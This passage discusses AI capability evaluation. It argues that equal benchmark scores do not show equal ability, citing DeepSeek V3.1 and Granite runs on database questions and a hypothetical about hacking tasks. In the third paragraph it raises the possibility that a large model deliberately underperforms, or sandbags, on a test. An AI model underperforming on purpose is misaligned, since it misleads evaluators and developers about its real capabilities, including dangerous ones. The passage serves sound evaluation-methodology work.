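Small and large models can score similarly even on tasks of moderate difficulty. One of the database questions in Roig's study included irrelevant tables. Granite passed 19 of 30 runs and DeepSeek V3.1 passed 20, although DeepSeek scored 34 points higher on the benchmark as a whole. In all ten of its failures, DeepSeek multiplied the value of the orders by a price from an irrelevant table. Granite sometimes did this too, but in four of its eleven failures it abandoned the question after wrongly concluding that a necessary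 table was missing.

A large model may also score badly because the evaluator hasn't brought out what it can do. On the task with six database questions, DeepSeek V3.1 often found that a company in the question didn't exist and substituted one with a similar name. The designers wanted an answer of zero but hadn't said so, so part of the score measured whether the model would guess this rule. After they added an instruction to inspect the database first and answer zero for missing companies, the average number of passes per set rose from 15.9 to 26.3 across eight sets of 30 runs.

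A large model may score as low as the known-failure baseline because it can't do the task or because it is deliberately underperforming, and the match doesn't show which. The evaluator can try clearer instructions, better tools, more attempts or extra training, and a large improvement would show that the first score understated the model's ability. If none of these helps, inability is more likely, but a method the evaluator didn't try might still work.

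The baseline can't set an upper limit on a larger model's ability, because it measures a different model. Even the larger model's own score shows only what that model achieved under the test conditions.

The difference between equal scores and equal ability matters most when the benchmark tests a dangerous skill. Suppose a new commercial model and a 0.6-billion-parameter open-weight model both pass 2 of 50 hacking tasks. These scores would not support a developer's claim that the new model adds no risk because the small one is already public. The small model may have passed the two easiest tasks and the large one two of the hardest. The large model may also have come close on twenty others and be able to complete them with a better harness, while the small model made no progress on them. Even if their hacking skills were equal, the test would not show how either model tends to behave or whether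 its safeguards work.
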